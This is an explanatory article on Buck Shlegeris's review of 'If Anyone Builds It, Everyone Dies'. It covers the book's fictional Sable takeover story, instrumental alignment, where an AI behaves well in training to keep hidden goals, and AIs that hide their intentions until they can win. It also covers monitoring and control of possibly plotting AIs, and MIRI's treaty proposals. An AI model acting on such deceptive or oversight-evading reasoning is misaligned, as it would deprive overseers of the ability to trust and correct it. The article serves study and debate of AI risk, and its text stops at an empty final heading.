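# Buck Shlegeris's Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

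## The book, the reviewer and his verdict

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025, and it appeared on the *New York Times* best-seller list of 5 October. The day after publication, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed it on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often argue. His review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, recommends the book to lay readers but rejects its thesis as the authors argue it. He also disliked their proposals and doubted that they make good spokesmen for the field. Shlegeris used to work with both authors. He takes the danger itself seriously, and Redwood exists largely to reduce it.

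### The book and its authors

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares left Google to join it in 2014 and is now its president. MIRI spent years on technical research into alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2023 it shifted towards warning policymakers and the public.

The book is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. Writers differ on how much more capable an AI must be to count as ASI, and some of the disagreement about the book comes from that difference.

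In Part 1 Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect powerful AI to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting the weights of a neural network, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until its outputs score well. Nobody can tell from the finished weights what each one does. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for competence favours systems that pursue goals, because such systems do better on many measures, but gives developers no way to choose the goals. In their view, an ASI would then have no particular concern for people and would want the resources they live on. Humans would lose to it much as they lose at chess to the program Stockfish, and as in chess, nobody can predict the exact moves.

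Part 2 tells the fictional story of an AI called Sable that escapes its developers' control and takes over the world. In Part 3, the authors call for a worldwide halt to development towards ASI.

"AI takeover" here means AI systems seizing control from humanity, whether or not everyone dies. Shlegeris's post originally conflated the two. His Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt commented that Shlegeris presumably did not expect literally everyone to die, at least not with high confidence, even if AIs took over. Shlegeris corrected the text and explained that he mentally substitutes "AI takeover" whenever somebody says "AI kills everyone".

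### The reviewer

Shlegeris has a degree in computer science from the Australian National University and worked at MIRI before joining Redwood, according to his staff biography, Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. In a November 2019 question-and-answer thread, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he described the MIRI job as about half technical research, most of which MIRI kept private, and half recruitment and outreach. For the second half, he interviewed engineers, chose participants for workshops on AI risk and taught classes at the workshops. Part of his work was presenting the basic case to newcomers, which is also the purpose of the book's first two parts.

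Shlegeris considered Yudkowsky, Soares and Paul Christiano far smarter than himself, and he had chosen MIRI partly because two of the three were there. But by January 2020 he had moved in many respects towards the view of Christiano, an alignment researcher with a rather different picture of the future.

The change of mind that matters most for the review was about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is fast, the world looks much as it does today until shortly before the decisive moment. The danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, and most alignment research falls to the few people who were worried in advance. If takeoff is slow, AI systems short of ASI transform the world first. Many alignment problems then appear in those weaker systems, where companies have their own reasons to work on them, and the people who were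 worried in advance do best to look for problems the companies will neglect. Shlegeris at first believed in fast takeoff. He says he began to change his mind about five years before the review, and he later concluded that some of his earlier disagreements with colleagues arose because he had assumed a fast takeoff without noticing.

Redwood's work fits the slower picture. It began empirical safety research in mid-2021, and in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say it focuses mostly on the risk of AI takeover. Shlegeris says there that it now looks for measures that are fairly easy to carry out but might not get done, including at a company that is moving fast and behaving recklessly. Because he works on such measures, he has an obvious stake in whether they can work. That does not make his criticisms wrong, but it helps explain what he chooses to criticise.

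### The test, and Part 1

Shlegeris based his review on the audiobook. He declined to forecast how the public would receive the book, since he does not think he is good at predicting how laypeople respond. Instead, he asked whether its arguments are reasonable enough that he *wants* them to persuade the intended readers. He judged the book's parts separately and considers the first two "the best available explanation" for general readers of why misaligned AI is a danger.

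Shlegeris thought Part 1 was very good and agreed with most of it. He found its account of neural networks reasonable and its analogy with evolution excellent. The analogy starts with natural selection, which in effect trained humans on a single measure, the number of copies of their genes they left behind. It produced creatures who like sugar and sex rather than creatures who care about gene copies. In ancestral conditions, those tastes tended to lead to more descendants, but in modern conditions they have led to diet drinks and contraception. Developers who train an AI to score well on some measure may likewise end up with a system that wants something else that merely correlated with high scores during training. The mismatch could stay invisible until the system has options it never had before.

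Shlegeris thinks the evolution analogy fails in a number of places that the authors do not discuss, though he adds that he would probably have disliked the discussion had they written it. He does not list these places, so a reader cannot tell how much of the analogy he accepts. It is presumably a good deal, since he still calls the treatment great. Critics of the analogy often object that evolution had no foresight, while developers choose the training data, examine the result and can train again.

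More specifically, he says the authors almost entirely ignore instrumental alignment, a term he doesn't explain. It usually means that an AI does what its developers want as a means to some other goal of its own. A system that has picked up an odd goal might understand that it is in training and that, if it misbehaves, training will change it and the goal will go unserved. It would then behave well, score highly and keep the goal. Early humans didn't know that natural selection was shaping them and couldn't have played along with it, so a writer who relies on an analogy with evolution can easily miss this possibility. On this point, a fuller Part 1 might have been more alarming, because good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of good goals if a system with bad goals would behave the same way.

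His other complaint is about which counterarguments the book answers. Most of them seemed to Shlegeris naive and rudimentary, while the ones he sees on Twitter, from people who know much more about AI than the book's intended readers, mostly go unanswered. He admits that he has no idea whether Yudkowsky and Soares chose wrongly for their audience, and he would like a second version of the book for the Twitter crowd. Joe Rogero replied under the review that the book's online supplement contains quite a few more answers that did not fit in the book, and he suspected that Shlegeris already knew this. Shlegeris had read some of the supplement and found it somewhat weaker than the book, perhaps because it goes into more detail. He rates the authors and MIRI's staff highly on simple conceptual arguments and lower on arguments that need close attention to detail. Rogero's reply addresses the complaint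 that answers are missing, but nobody in the thread discussed whether the supplement's answers are good enough.

Shlegeris was a little surprised by how much he enjoyed the book, because he often finds it annoying to read Yudkowsky and Soares on AI. He explained in a comment that he mostly runs into their writing on finer technical questions, which he likes much less than their introductory writing. He also thought they had set out the arguments more cleanly than before. Another commenter, Nina Panickssery, agreed that she would recommend the book to laypeople, and predicted that it would improve the average layperson's understanding of "AI risk arguments", which she later changed to "MIRI's AI risk arguments". The edit narrows her praise, because a reader could understand MIRI's case much better and still know little about the case against it.

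### The Sable story

Shlegeris calls Part 2 solid. The authors try to present Sable's developer as a very responsible company, but he noticed that the company omits some precautions he would take with a team of ten and reasonable cooperation from everyone else. He does not count this heavily against the story, because readers can take it to be about a real company that is not impressively responsible.

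Shlegeris raises his one quibble with the plot in a footnote. In the story, the company discovers how to run the AI in parallel on a great many chips. It then increases the number of chips massively and suddenly, and the AI starts plotting against the company. Shlegeris accepts that such a technique could improve an AI's abilities very quickly, but he finds it somewhat implausible that the engineers would go straight to the enormous run. He thinks they would probably try the technique with a few chips, then with more, if only for practical reasons. He grants, though, that gradual scaling would probably not have saved humanity from a company as incautious as the ones he expects.

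In a reply under the review, Vaniver disputed even the premise. He recalled that an exploratory version of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had run for about a week without much supervision before people discovered how well it was playing. But his main point was that gradual scaling might make no difference. Suppose the company runs Sable on 200 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), then on 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000, and the worrying behaviour starts at 40,000. The run on 20,000 looks fine. The next run uses five times the number of chips at which the trouble begins, and by then the AI may be capable enough to conceal it. There may have been a range above 40,000 in which Sable would have misbehaved and failed to hide it, but the company did no runs in that range.

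The argument depends on how much the number of chips grows between runs. Suppose the AI starts behaving badly at *B* chips and becomes able to hide it at *H* chips. A run reveals the bad behaviour only if it uses at least *B* chips and fewer than *H*. If each run uses *s* times as many chips as the last, the company can be sure of having a run in that range, without knowing where it lies, only when *H* is at least *s* times *B*. Tenfold steps are therefore safe only if hiding takes at least ten times as many chips as misbehaving, while doubling is safe if hiding takes at least twice as many.

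Vaniver expected the reply that real laboratories would scale up in twofold steps, and asked how confident anyone could be that twofold is small enough. On his own figures, doubling would help a good deal. Starting from 200 chips, the company would reach 25,600 and then 51,200, just past the 40,000 at which the trouble begins. The 51,200-chip run would expose Sable unless the AI could already hide its behaviour at that scale, whereas the tenfold schedule fails if the AI becomes able to hide it at any scale up to 200,000 chips. But the figure of 40,000 is only an illustration, and no one in the exchange offered evidence about how wide the range would be in which a real system misbehaves but cannot yet hide it. If an AI learned to do both at nearly the same scale, even very small steps would miss that range.

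All of this assumes that somebody is watching, and Vaniver conceded that the story is strained on this point. A company that puts all its chips on one project would normally monitor the run, and someone would probably lose their job if the model stopped thinking an hour in. He thought a few extra details would fix this. The only observer might be an engineer responsible for keeping the chips busy, who mistakes Sable's changes to its internal language for an efficiency gain. With this fix, Vaniver comes close to agreeing with what Shlegeris had already granted, that the company's caution matters more than the size of the steps.

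### "Half as good"

Near the end of his review, Shlegeris writes that nothing else he knows of for laypeople is "half as good" at conveying what AI and superintelligence are and why misalignment is worth worrying about. He felt it was a shocking oversight that nobody had written such a book earlier.

Darren McKee asked in the comments under the review whether Shlegeris had read *Uncontrollable*, McKee's own introduction to the subject for general readers. McKee acknowledged his conflict of interest and had read only forty pages of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said he had hoped the new book would clearly supplant his own, but the more reviews he read, the less sure he was that it did. Shlegeris replied that he had seen copies of *Uncontrollable* around but had never read it. He said McKee might be entirely right, and apologised if so. He asked for digital and audio copies, but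 warned that he might not get to them.

Shlegeris's superlative thus covers only the books he had read, as he said himself, so it is weak evidence of how the book ranks. William Kiely did know both books. Before IABIED came out, he gave it a 75 per cent chance of replacing *Uncontrollable* as his top recommendation. After listening to the audiobook, he did not think it was better, but he wanted to reread it in print before deciding.

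## The main disagreement: whether the argument supports the title

Shlegeris's praise does not extend to the book's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares often say that if anyone builds ASI with techniques like today's, everyone dies. Shlegeris is "quite sympathetic" to something like this caveated thesis. But in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he complains that they also frequently state or imply that if anyone builds ASI, everyone dies, whatever the techniques or circumstances. This uncaveated thesis is the title taken literally. The caveated thesis covers only what would happen if a company built ASI with the methods it has now. Forecasting what will happen requires a further premise about what the world will be like when somebody does build it.

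### Two routes to the title

Shlegeris sets out two ways of supplying the premise. One runs as follows:

1. Building ASI with current techniques, in a world much like the present one, would kill everyone.
2. Tricky hypothesis 1: ASI will in fact arrive in a world very similar to today's, either because weaker AI will have negligible effects before then or because ASI will come very soon.
3. Therefore, everyone will die.

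The other starts from the same place but allows for change:

1. As before, building ASI with current techniques, in a world much like the present one, would kill everyone.
2. However, ASI might arrive in a very different world. It might be decades away, fairly powerful AI might be available for a while beforehand, and researchers might have far more experience of getting AIs to do things.
3. Tricky hypothesis 2: these differences don't matter for the outcome.
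4. Therefore, everyone will die.

When Shlegeris worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he thought they were relying on hypothesis 1, though he says he may have misunderstood them. He made the same argument himself until he began to change his mind about takeoff speed. He now thinks they rely on hypothesis 2, because they are agnostic about when ASI will arrive and do not want to claim that weaker AI will be unimportant. Without a claim on either point, they have no grounds for saying that the world will stay much the same, so they must think that the changes won't help.

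Shlegeris makes three separate complaints. First, he thinks the authors slide between the caveated and uncaveated theses, which would be a fault of exposition even if both were true. Second, he thinks they omit something important by writing almost nothing about how the world may have changed by the time ASI arrives. He imagines ASI being developed by researchers who already have much more powerful AI than today's and are used to seeing it take unintended actions with noticeably bad consequences. Third, he thinks hypothesis 2 is false, because the path to ASI will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk. This third complaint drives his disagreement with the authors about how likely takeover is and what to do about it.

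Some invented numbers show how much depends on hypothesis 2. Suppose AI takeover is 95 per cent likely if ASI arrives in a world like today's and 30 per cent likely if it arrives in a changed world, and suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the world will have changed. The total probability of takeover is then

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.095 + 0.27 = 0.365,

or 36.5 per cent. If change makes no difference, the 30 per cent becomes 95 per cent and so does the total, however likely change is. Hypothesis 1 raises the total by a different means. With the risk in a changed world still at 30 per cent but only a 10 per cent chance of change, the total is 88.5 per cent.

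So a reader can be 95 per cent sure of the caveated thesis and still put the overall risk at little more than a third. To reach an overall risk of 90 per cent with the same 90 per cent chance of change, the reader would need to put the risk in the changed world at about 89 per cent. The changed world might even be more dangerous. A commenter under the review guessed that the spread of weaker AI would create so much economic momentum that AI development would be harder to stop once systems became really risky.

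### Would a few years of human-level AI help?

Shlegeris had argued about this with people at MIRI the month before the book came out, after MIRI posted *The Problem* on LessWrong in August 2025. *The Problem* is an introduction to extinction risk, written independently of the book. It claimed that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Greenblatt objected to this claim in the comments, and a defender of the piece conceded that it was hyperbole. Go programs had taken about eight years to get from playing at all to vastly outstripping any human, and chess programs had taken around forty years to go from human-comparable to seriously superhuman. The defender offered a milder version, that humans usually stop being able to compete within a handful of years, and asked whether the core point would still hold.

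Shlegeris answered that the milder version substantially complicates the argument for takeover. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and every remote job exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, it becomes far more obvious to everyone that AI is a huge deal. Researchers can also use the human-level AIs for alignment research and study them to learn when serious misalignment appears and which remedies work. These AIs can help guard against stronger systems, or do jobs that researchers would not trust a superintelligence to do. They may themselves be misaligned, but Shlegeris thinks people could probably control them. He put the chance of AI takeover at about 35 per cent.

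Someone who had helped edit MIRI's piece replied that most of its points also hold if takeoff is slow, so a brief explainer didn't need to raise the distinction. Shlegeris compared this to warning that an enemy will invade the east coast of the United States when you don't know whether it will land in the east or the west. Even if you would recommend a larger army either way, the warning would misdescribe what you expect and make your argument harder to assess. The editor thought a fairer comparison was with someone who shouts about an invasion and is then told off for not mentioning that a western landing would be moderately better. The editor wasn't sure it would be better, and added that the audience knew no geography anyway. Shlegeris thought the audience would easily grasp the difference between several years of human-level AI and a sudden superintelligence. His analogy supports the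 complaint about omission, but it doesn't show that hypothesis 2 is false, because he stipulates that the coast makes no difference to the forecast or the remedy.

Yudkowsky then defended the substance of hypothesis 2 with an analogy about raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down your city. Whatever you learn while it is small has to carry over correctly, the first time, to a dragon that can defeat your army. This is still true if the dragon takes a decade to mature instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners. In *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong question prompted by reviews of the book, the poster calls this story the only explanation so far of why gradual progress wouldn't help, and argues that it rests on the same assumptions as the claim it is meant to support. Whether or not the analogy works, it supports Shlegeris's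 reading of Yudkowsky, at least, because it shows that he thinks the problem survives gradual change.

Shlegeris agreed that no plan removes all the risk from that step. But Yudkowsky's argument requires that the step will *probably* fail, and a difference between two situations does not show that by itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Shlegeris also distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win, which the dragon story treats as one. If AIs start plotting well after they could win, people will first have AIs that are more capable than humans, are not plotting and can help with alignment. If they start well before, people can catch weak plotters and test remedies. The bad case is that AIs reach both levels at about the same time, and he saw no strong argument for expecting that. He did not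 think his own arguments were very robust either, but he thought Yudkowsky had not answered them.

The Australian machine is a poor match for an AI because an ASI may be able to tell whether it has a genuine opportunity to take over, and behave differently when it does. Another commenter described a similar case, a satellite whose test mode and launch mode run significantly different code. Engineers may test it only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode. Shlegeris accepts that adversarial AI is what makes the step frightening, because such an AI may show its intentions only when showing them can no longer hurt it. He therefore aims to make sure that the AIs are not adversarial by the time they could take over. He would stage false takeover opportunities for AIs well short of ASI and work on their alignment then.

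Yudkowsky next imagined two dozen things changing between the period when failures are survivable and the period when they are not. Half of them give some earlier sign, and clever researchers foresee another six. If a third of the researchers' solutions fail because of the six changes they missed, everyone dies. Shlegeris didn't see why two dozen things would change, since machine learning does not normally have many massive discontinuities of that kind. Someone else pointed out that solutions can back each other up. If any one of several monitors can trigger a shutdown, the failure of a third of them need not be fatal.

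A later dialogue, *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, considers twenty-four independent requirements, each with a 95 per cent chance of success. The chance of meeting them all is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, each would need a chance of about 99.6 per cent. One of the two speakers suspects that the low total comes from choosing to count twenty-four separate requirements. The same reasoning would rule out image generators, which have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right at once. A commenter replied that multiplying is sound if every stage is really required and each probability takes account of the earlier successes. The commenter added that if a team keeps noticing problems only after they occur, that is a reason to expect it to miss the next one too.

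Nobody offered evidence for the number twenty-four, or for how independent the failures would be. Shlegeris said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if strange new behaviour appeared with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and was absent from weaker models even when researchers went back and looked for it. He didn't think many such cases had turned up. He argued that it was possible to learn from weaker systems, but he expected real companies to be wildly more reckless than the careful developers in his examples.

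### Whether the caveat is enough

Some readers thought Shlegeris was attacking a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make. Karl von Wendt, commenting on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, pointed out that the book's first chapter restricts the claim to ASI built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. On his reading, the book does not imply hypothesis 2. William Kiely suggested that the "it" in the title might already include the caveat. These are fair replies to the complaint about sliding between theses, though Shlegeris had himself said that the caveat is often there. Von Wendt also argued that if nobody can stop ASI from being built as soon as it is technically possible, the world won't differ enough from today's to make the title wrong. But that is hypothesis 1 if he means that little will change, or hypothesis 2 if he means that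 the changes won't be enough.

Raemon's LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* (2025) is the fullest defence of the title. Raemon doubts that most critics really disagree with the book's thesis. He takes "it" to mean an AI smart enough to confidently defeat humanity, and "current techniques" to mean any method in which engineers grow a system through opaque training and cannot make a decent guess about what the next run will produce. On this reading, someone who expects researchers' understanding to improve dramatically before ASI does not contradict the book, because its claim does not cover ASI built with that understanding. Raemon thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that everyone would die if anyone built it, and an 80 per cent chance that the results would be unrecoverably catastrophic.

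Greenblatt called this a motte and bailey, which means making an ambitious claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that everyone would die if people built superintelligence directly by scaling up something like current methods, with no better understanding. The ambitious one is that on the current trajectory everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, barring a miracle or a pause of more than, say, fifteen years. Greenblatt expects that by default people will have huge amounts of AI labour before they have superintelligence, and thinks this labour may well have produced a different way of building AI by then. He doesn't assume that the new way would be safer. Raemon admitted that the phrasing had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish", and agreed that people could reasonably disagree about how different the techniques would need to be.

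Greenblatt's argument is stronger. Each improvement the caveat excludes makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative about what will happen. MIRI had also quantified the broad claim: its research leadership thinks extinction is more than 90 per cent likely if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. That estimate is not conditional on which techniques are used, so it is a forecast for the world's current path. A forecast that high requires hypothesis 1, hypothesis 2 or some mixture of them.

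### How confident to be

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected mainly to the book's level of confidence. He had not finished the book, but took it to be defending a probability of death above 98 per cent if people build ASI on the current trajectory. He considered that unreasonable for something so complex and poorly understood. He thought a probability above 20 per cent was highly defensible and enough to support many of the same conclusions. Raemon complained that Nanda was responding to the book's air of confidence instead of its arguments. Nanda replied that his real objection was not to any specific argument. Many of them seemed to him like things that might or might not be true, which he thought was not enough to justify a claim of 98 per cent.

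In a footnote, Shlegeris also doubts the caveated thesis. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares reason about arbitrarily intelligent systems when they should consider AIs just capable enough to count as ASI. Their case that an AI will acquire badly misaligned goals and conspire against people is much weaker for these less capable AIs. He also doubts that a misaligned ASI would necessarily kill everyone while taking over. A wildly superintelligent AI could seize control without much killing, though one barely able to win might have to kill people to take their resources, even if it would prefer not to.

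Shlegeris would have been "entirely on board" with a more modest book. It would argue that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, and that there are several reasons to think people might prevent an AI takeover. None of these reasons is airtight, and many depend on every company with dangerous models carrying out safety measures competently. He would also endorse demanding that AI developers show that the probability of extinction is extremely low, and he thinks they are not on track to justify that confidence.

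### The two hypotheses in late 2026

Another commenter, Max H, argued in September 2025 that both hypotheses had become more plausible over the previous four years. AI systems could earn gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their wider economic effects were still modest. Investment was soaring, mostly on speculation. Deployed systems noticeably sped up software engineering, but it was not clear that they helped AI research much. He thought this should surprise Shlegeris and Christiano more than Yudkowsky and Soares.

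The evidence on AI research has since changed a great deal. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in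 October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' labour. Progress comes partly from computing power and partly from better algorithms, so if computing power is growing at the same rate as before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast once she allows for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it must have increased by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for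 every day that passes outside.

METR was not testing Shlegeris's hypotheses, so applying its findings to them requires inference. Hypothesis 1 can rest on either the claim that AI short of ASI will have negligible effects or the claim that ASI will come very soon. The findings make the first claim hard to maintain, at least for AI research, but the acceleration they show makes the second more plausible. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A company that built it on that schedule would have an enormous AI workforce but would be working under much the same laws and institutions as now. Whether that is "a world like today's" depends on whether the workforce or the laws and institutions matter for survival.

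Hypothesis 2 is harder to judge from these figures, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and much alignment research doesn't have clear answers. If AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, the changed world could be worse than today's, and the 30 per cent in the invented example would be too low. If it speeds up both equally, researchers may get through just as much safety work before ASI, but governments and the public will have less time to react. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also gives Shlegeris some support. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shlegeris's case against hypothesis 2 depends on AI substantially helping with research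 while posing little catastrophic risk, for long enough that people can use it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

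## The call for a halt and the case for smaller measures

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt, which is the obvious remedy if the danger will not fall much in the years before ASI. Shlegeris would put most of the effort into reducing the risk during those years. He states this preference in a single sentence, so readers have to piece together most of the argument for it from his comments and his colleagues' work.

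### Eight chips and a research ban

The demand that drew the most attention concerns computer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that international monitoring might begin with anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. They mean Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that costs about $30,000 and has perhaps three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. A gaming computer falls far below this limit. Exceeding it would take nine H100s, which cost at least $270,000.

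Nobody claims that nine H100s are dangerous. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, admits that something would be lost if such a limit became law. It sees no point in finding out exactly how large a data centre can safely be, because a limit that is too high kills everyone, while one that is too low holds up a few people's interesting projects. This is a good reason to err on the low side, but it would favour four chips over eight just as well, so the number has to come from what people will tolerate.

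They also want a research ban, because a limit on chips works only while building powerful AI takes a lot of computing power. Better methods would let people build it with fewer chips.

### The draft agreement

The website also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters stress that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) goes through the agreement's fifteen articles.

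Engineers measure the computing used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under both drafts, developers could train freely with up to 10²² FLOP. Above that, they would have to report the training and accept monitoring, and they could not exceed 10²⁴. The limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, is 10²³. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, and by 2025 about thirty models had exceeded that amount. The agreement would therefore forbid anyone to train a new model with even a tenth of the computing used for GPT-4, which is stricter than a freeze at the current frontier.

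The chip limit in both drafts is sixteen H100s or their equivalent, twice the book's figure and about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Governments would have to move any larger cluster into monitored facilities, within 120 days under the website draft. According to *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the website's commentary on this rule, the drafters chose sixteen partly because it fits the training limits. Suppose the chips run at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, in which each can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they do

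16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶

operations a second. They would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²³ in about ten weeks, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. With eight chips, each of these times doubles.

Progress in training methods would weaken the limits. For example, if training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, not far short of GPT-4's scale. The agreement therefore restricts research on more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread across many sites. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would stay legal, and a technical body could lower the thresholds as the field advanced.

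The two drafts differ most in who makes decisions. The website version creates a new international agency under a fifteen-member council, which consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members and settles most questions by majority. The November version starts as a deal between the United States and China, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run on site. Two governments are easier to bring into an agreement than fifteen, but their decisions would have to be unanimous, so either could block any of them.

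Signatories could respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, they could take targeted cyber or military action. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, keep collateral harm low and stop once the attempt to build ASI ended. MIRI argues that states frightened of ASI might attack each other anyway, and that the agreement would give them other options first.

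Finding hidden chips may be harder than agreeing on the limits. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the book's website, describes stopping production of new AI chips as simple because few suppliers make them. Making sure that existing chips run only low-capability AIs and are not used for new research is harder, though the page calls it manageable. The commentary on the chip rule also concedes that inspections might not expose a government that set out to cheat, so it relies on intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections.

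MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then move through voluntary disclosures and joint tests of verification to binding limits. Several of these early steps are themselves fairly incremental, but in a footnote to the website draft, the drafters advise against measures that only keep open the option of a later shutdown. They think the situation is already out of control and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

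### What Shlegeris objected to

Shlegeris's review discusses policy much less than the drafts do. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he rates Part 3 between "okay and awful" and would plausibly tell readers to skip it. He does not dispute its account of why engineering is hard when feedback is poor and the science is weak, or its objections to naive plans such as training an AI to be curious so that it keeps humanity around. He mentions the proposal to ban or restrict GPU clusters, "perhaps as small as 8 GPUs!", along with "some other calls to action", and does not think the ideas are very good. His complaint is that these are poor interventions to push for, not that they lack detail, and he had heard that the online material was more detailed. He does not analyse a treaty, and MIRI's full agreement came out two months later.

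Shlegeris adds that "relatively incremental interventions seem much more promising to me", and that this follows from the disagreement about tricky hypothesis 2. In a comment on the review, RobertM asked whether Shlegeris thought Part 3 was awful because it failed to answer unpublished plans or for some other reason. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the review also appeared, David Mathers quoted the sentence about incremental interventions and asked for the reasoning behind it. Shlegeris does not seem to have answered either question.

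Invented numbers can illustrate how the reasoning might go. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 35 per cent and a halt would cut it to 5. A campaign that raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point would then lower the overall risk by 0.3 points. Suppose also that an easy precaution would cut the risk by 2 points, and that a campaign for it has a one in four chance of getting companies to adopt it. That campaign would lower the risk by an average of 0.5 points, so it looks like the better use of a year. But if hypothesis 2 is true, the precaution achieves almost nothing, and even a small chance of a halt is worth more.

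So rejecting hypothesis 2 gives smaller measures some value, but it doesn't make a halt a bad idea. People could probably use the opportunities before ASI better if they had more time. The preference for smaller measures also depends on a judgement, which the review doesn't defend, about what governments and companies can be persuaded to do. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who shares much of Shlegeris's criticism of the book, is much friendlier to a ban than he or the philosopher William MacAskill.

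A later comment suggests that Shlegeris largely objects to pushing for a halt in the world as it is. Someone told him that the book was right about pausing, and that he presumably worked on safety for a racing industry only because he felt forced to. He replied that if the median person had his beliefs, the world would handle AI risk "extremely differently", though he didn't know whether "pause now" would describe its response well. He thought the actual world was making a huge error by not being much more cautious.

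### From alchemy to the moon

Shlegeris's other complaint about Part 3 is that it gives only a brief and unconvincing reply to automated alignment research, the plan to use AI systems to do the research that would make later, stronger systems safe. The plan starts with AIs about as able as good human researchers. Because these AIs may be misaligned, people use monitoring and other safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AIs are plotting. The AIs then help work out how to make AIs trustworthy. Once people have good reason to trust a generation of AIs, that generation takes over more of the work and aligns its successor. Shlegeris thinks the book doesn't answer the most thoughtful versions of the plan, but admits that hardly anyone has published them.

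Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's agreement, replied under the review that this asked too much of the book. He particularly liked the book's comparison of alignment research with alchemy. After reading or skimming nearly every AI safety paper of 2024, he thought the field was at a very early stage, with no principled understanding of anything. He understood Shlegeris to accept roughly this picture but to expect AI help to take the field "from alchemy to first-shot-moon-landing" in about three years. Scher wrote that people are right to find this very crazy at first glance, though after thinking about it he found it only moderately crazy. He considered the poor state of the field sufficient reason for a moratorium, regardless of the book's arguments about how hard alignment is.

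He also suggested how Shlegeris might disagree. Perhaps the alchemists only need to fly a blimp on the first try, or perhaps AI will improve without any big jumps, in which case there is no single first try and nobody needs a principled understanding. Shlegeris had argued something close to the second possibility against Yudkowsky the month before.

Three years also understates how much research could be done if AIs do the work. If alignment researchers got the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra estimates for AI research in 2026, three calendar years would amount to about thirty years of research. That makes the plan look less crazy, provided that AI speeds up alignment as much as it speeds up everything else. Scher's comparison suggests that it might not, since alchemists with no way to tell a good theory from a bad one would gain little from working ten times as fast.

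### When the AI researcher holds back

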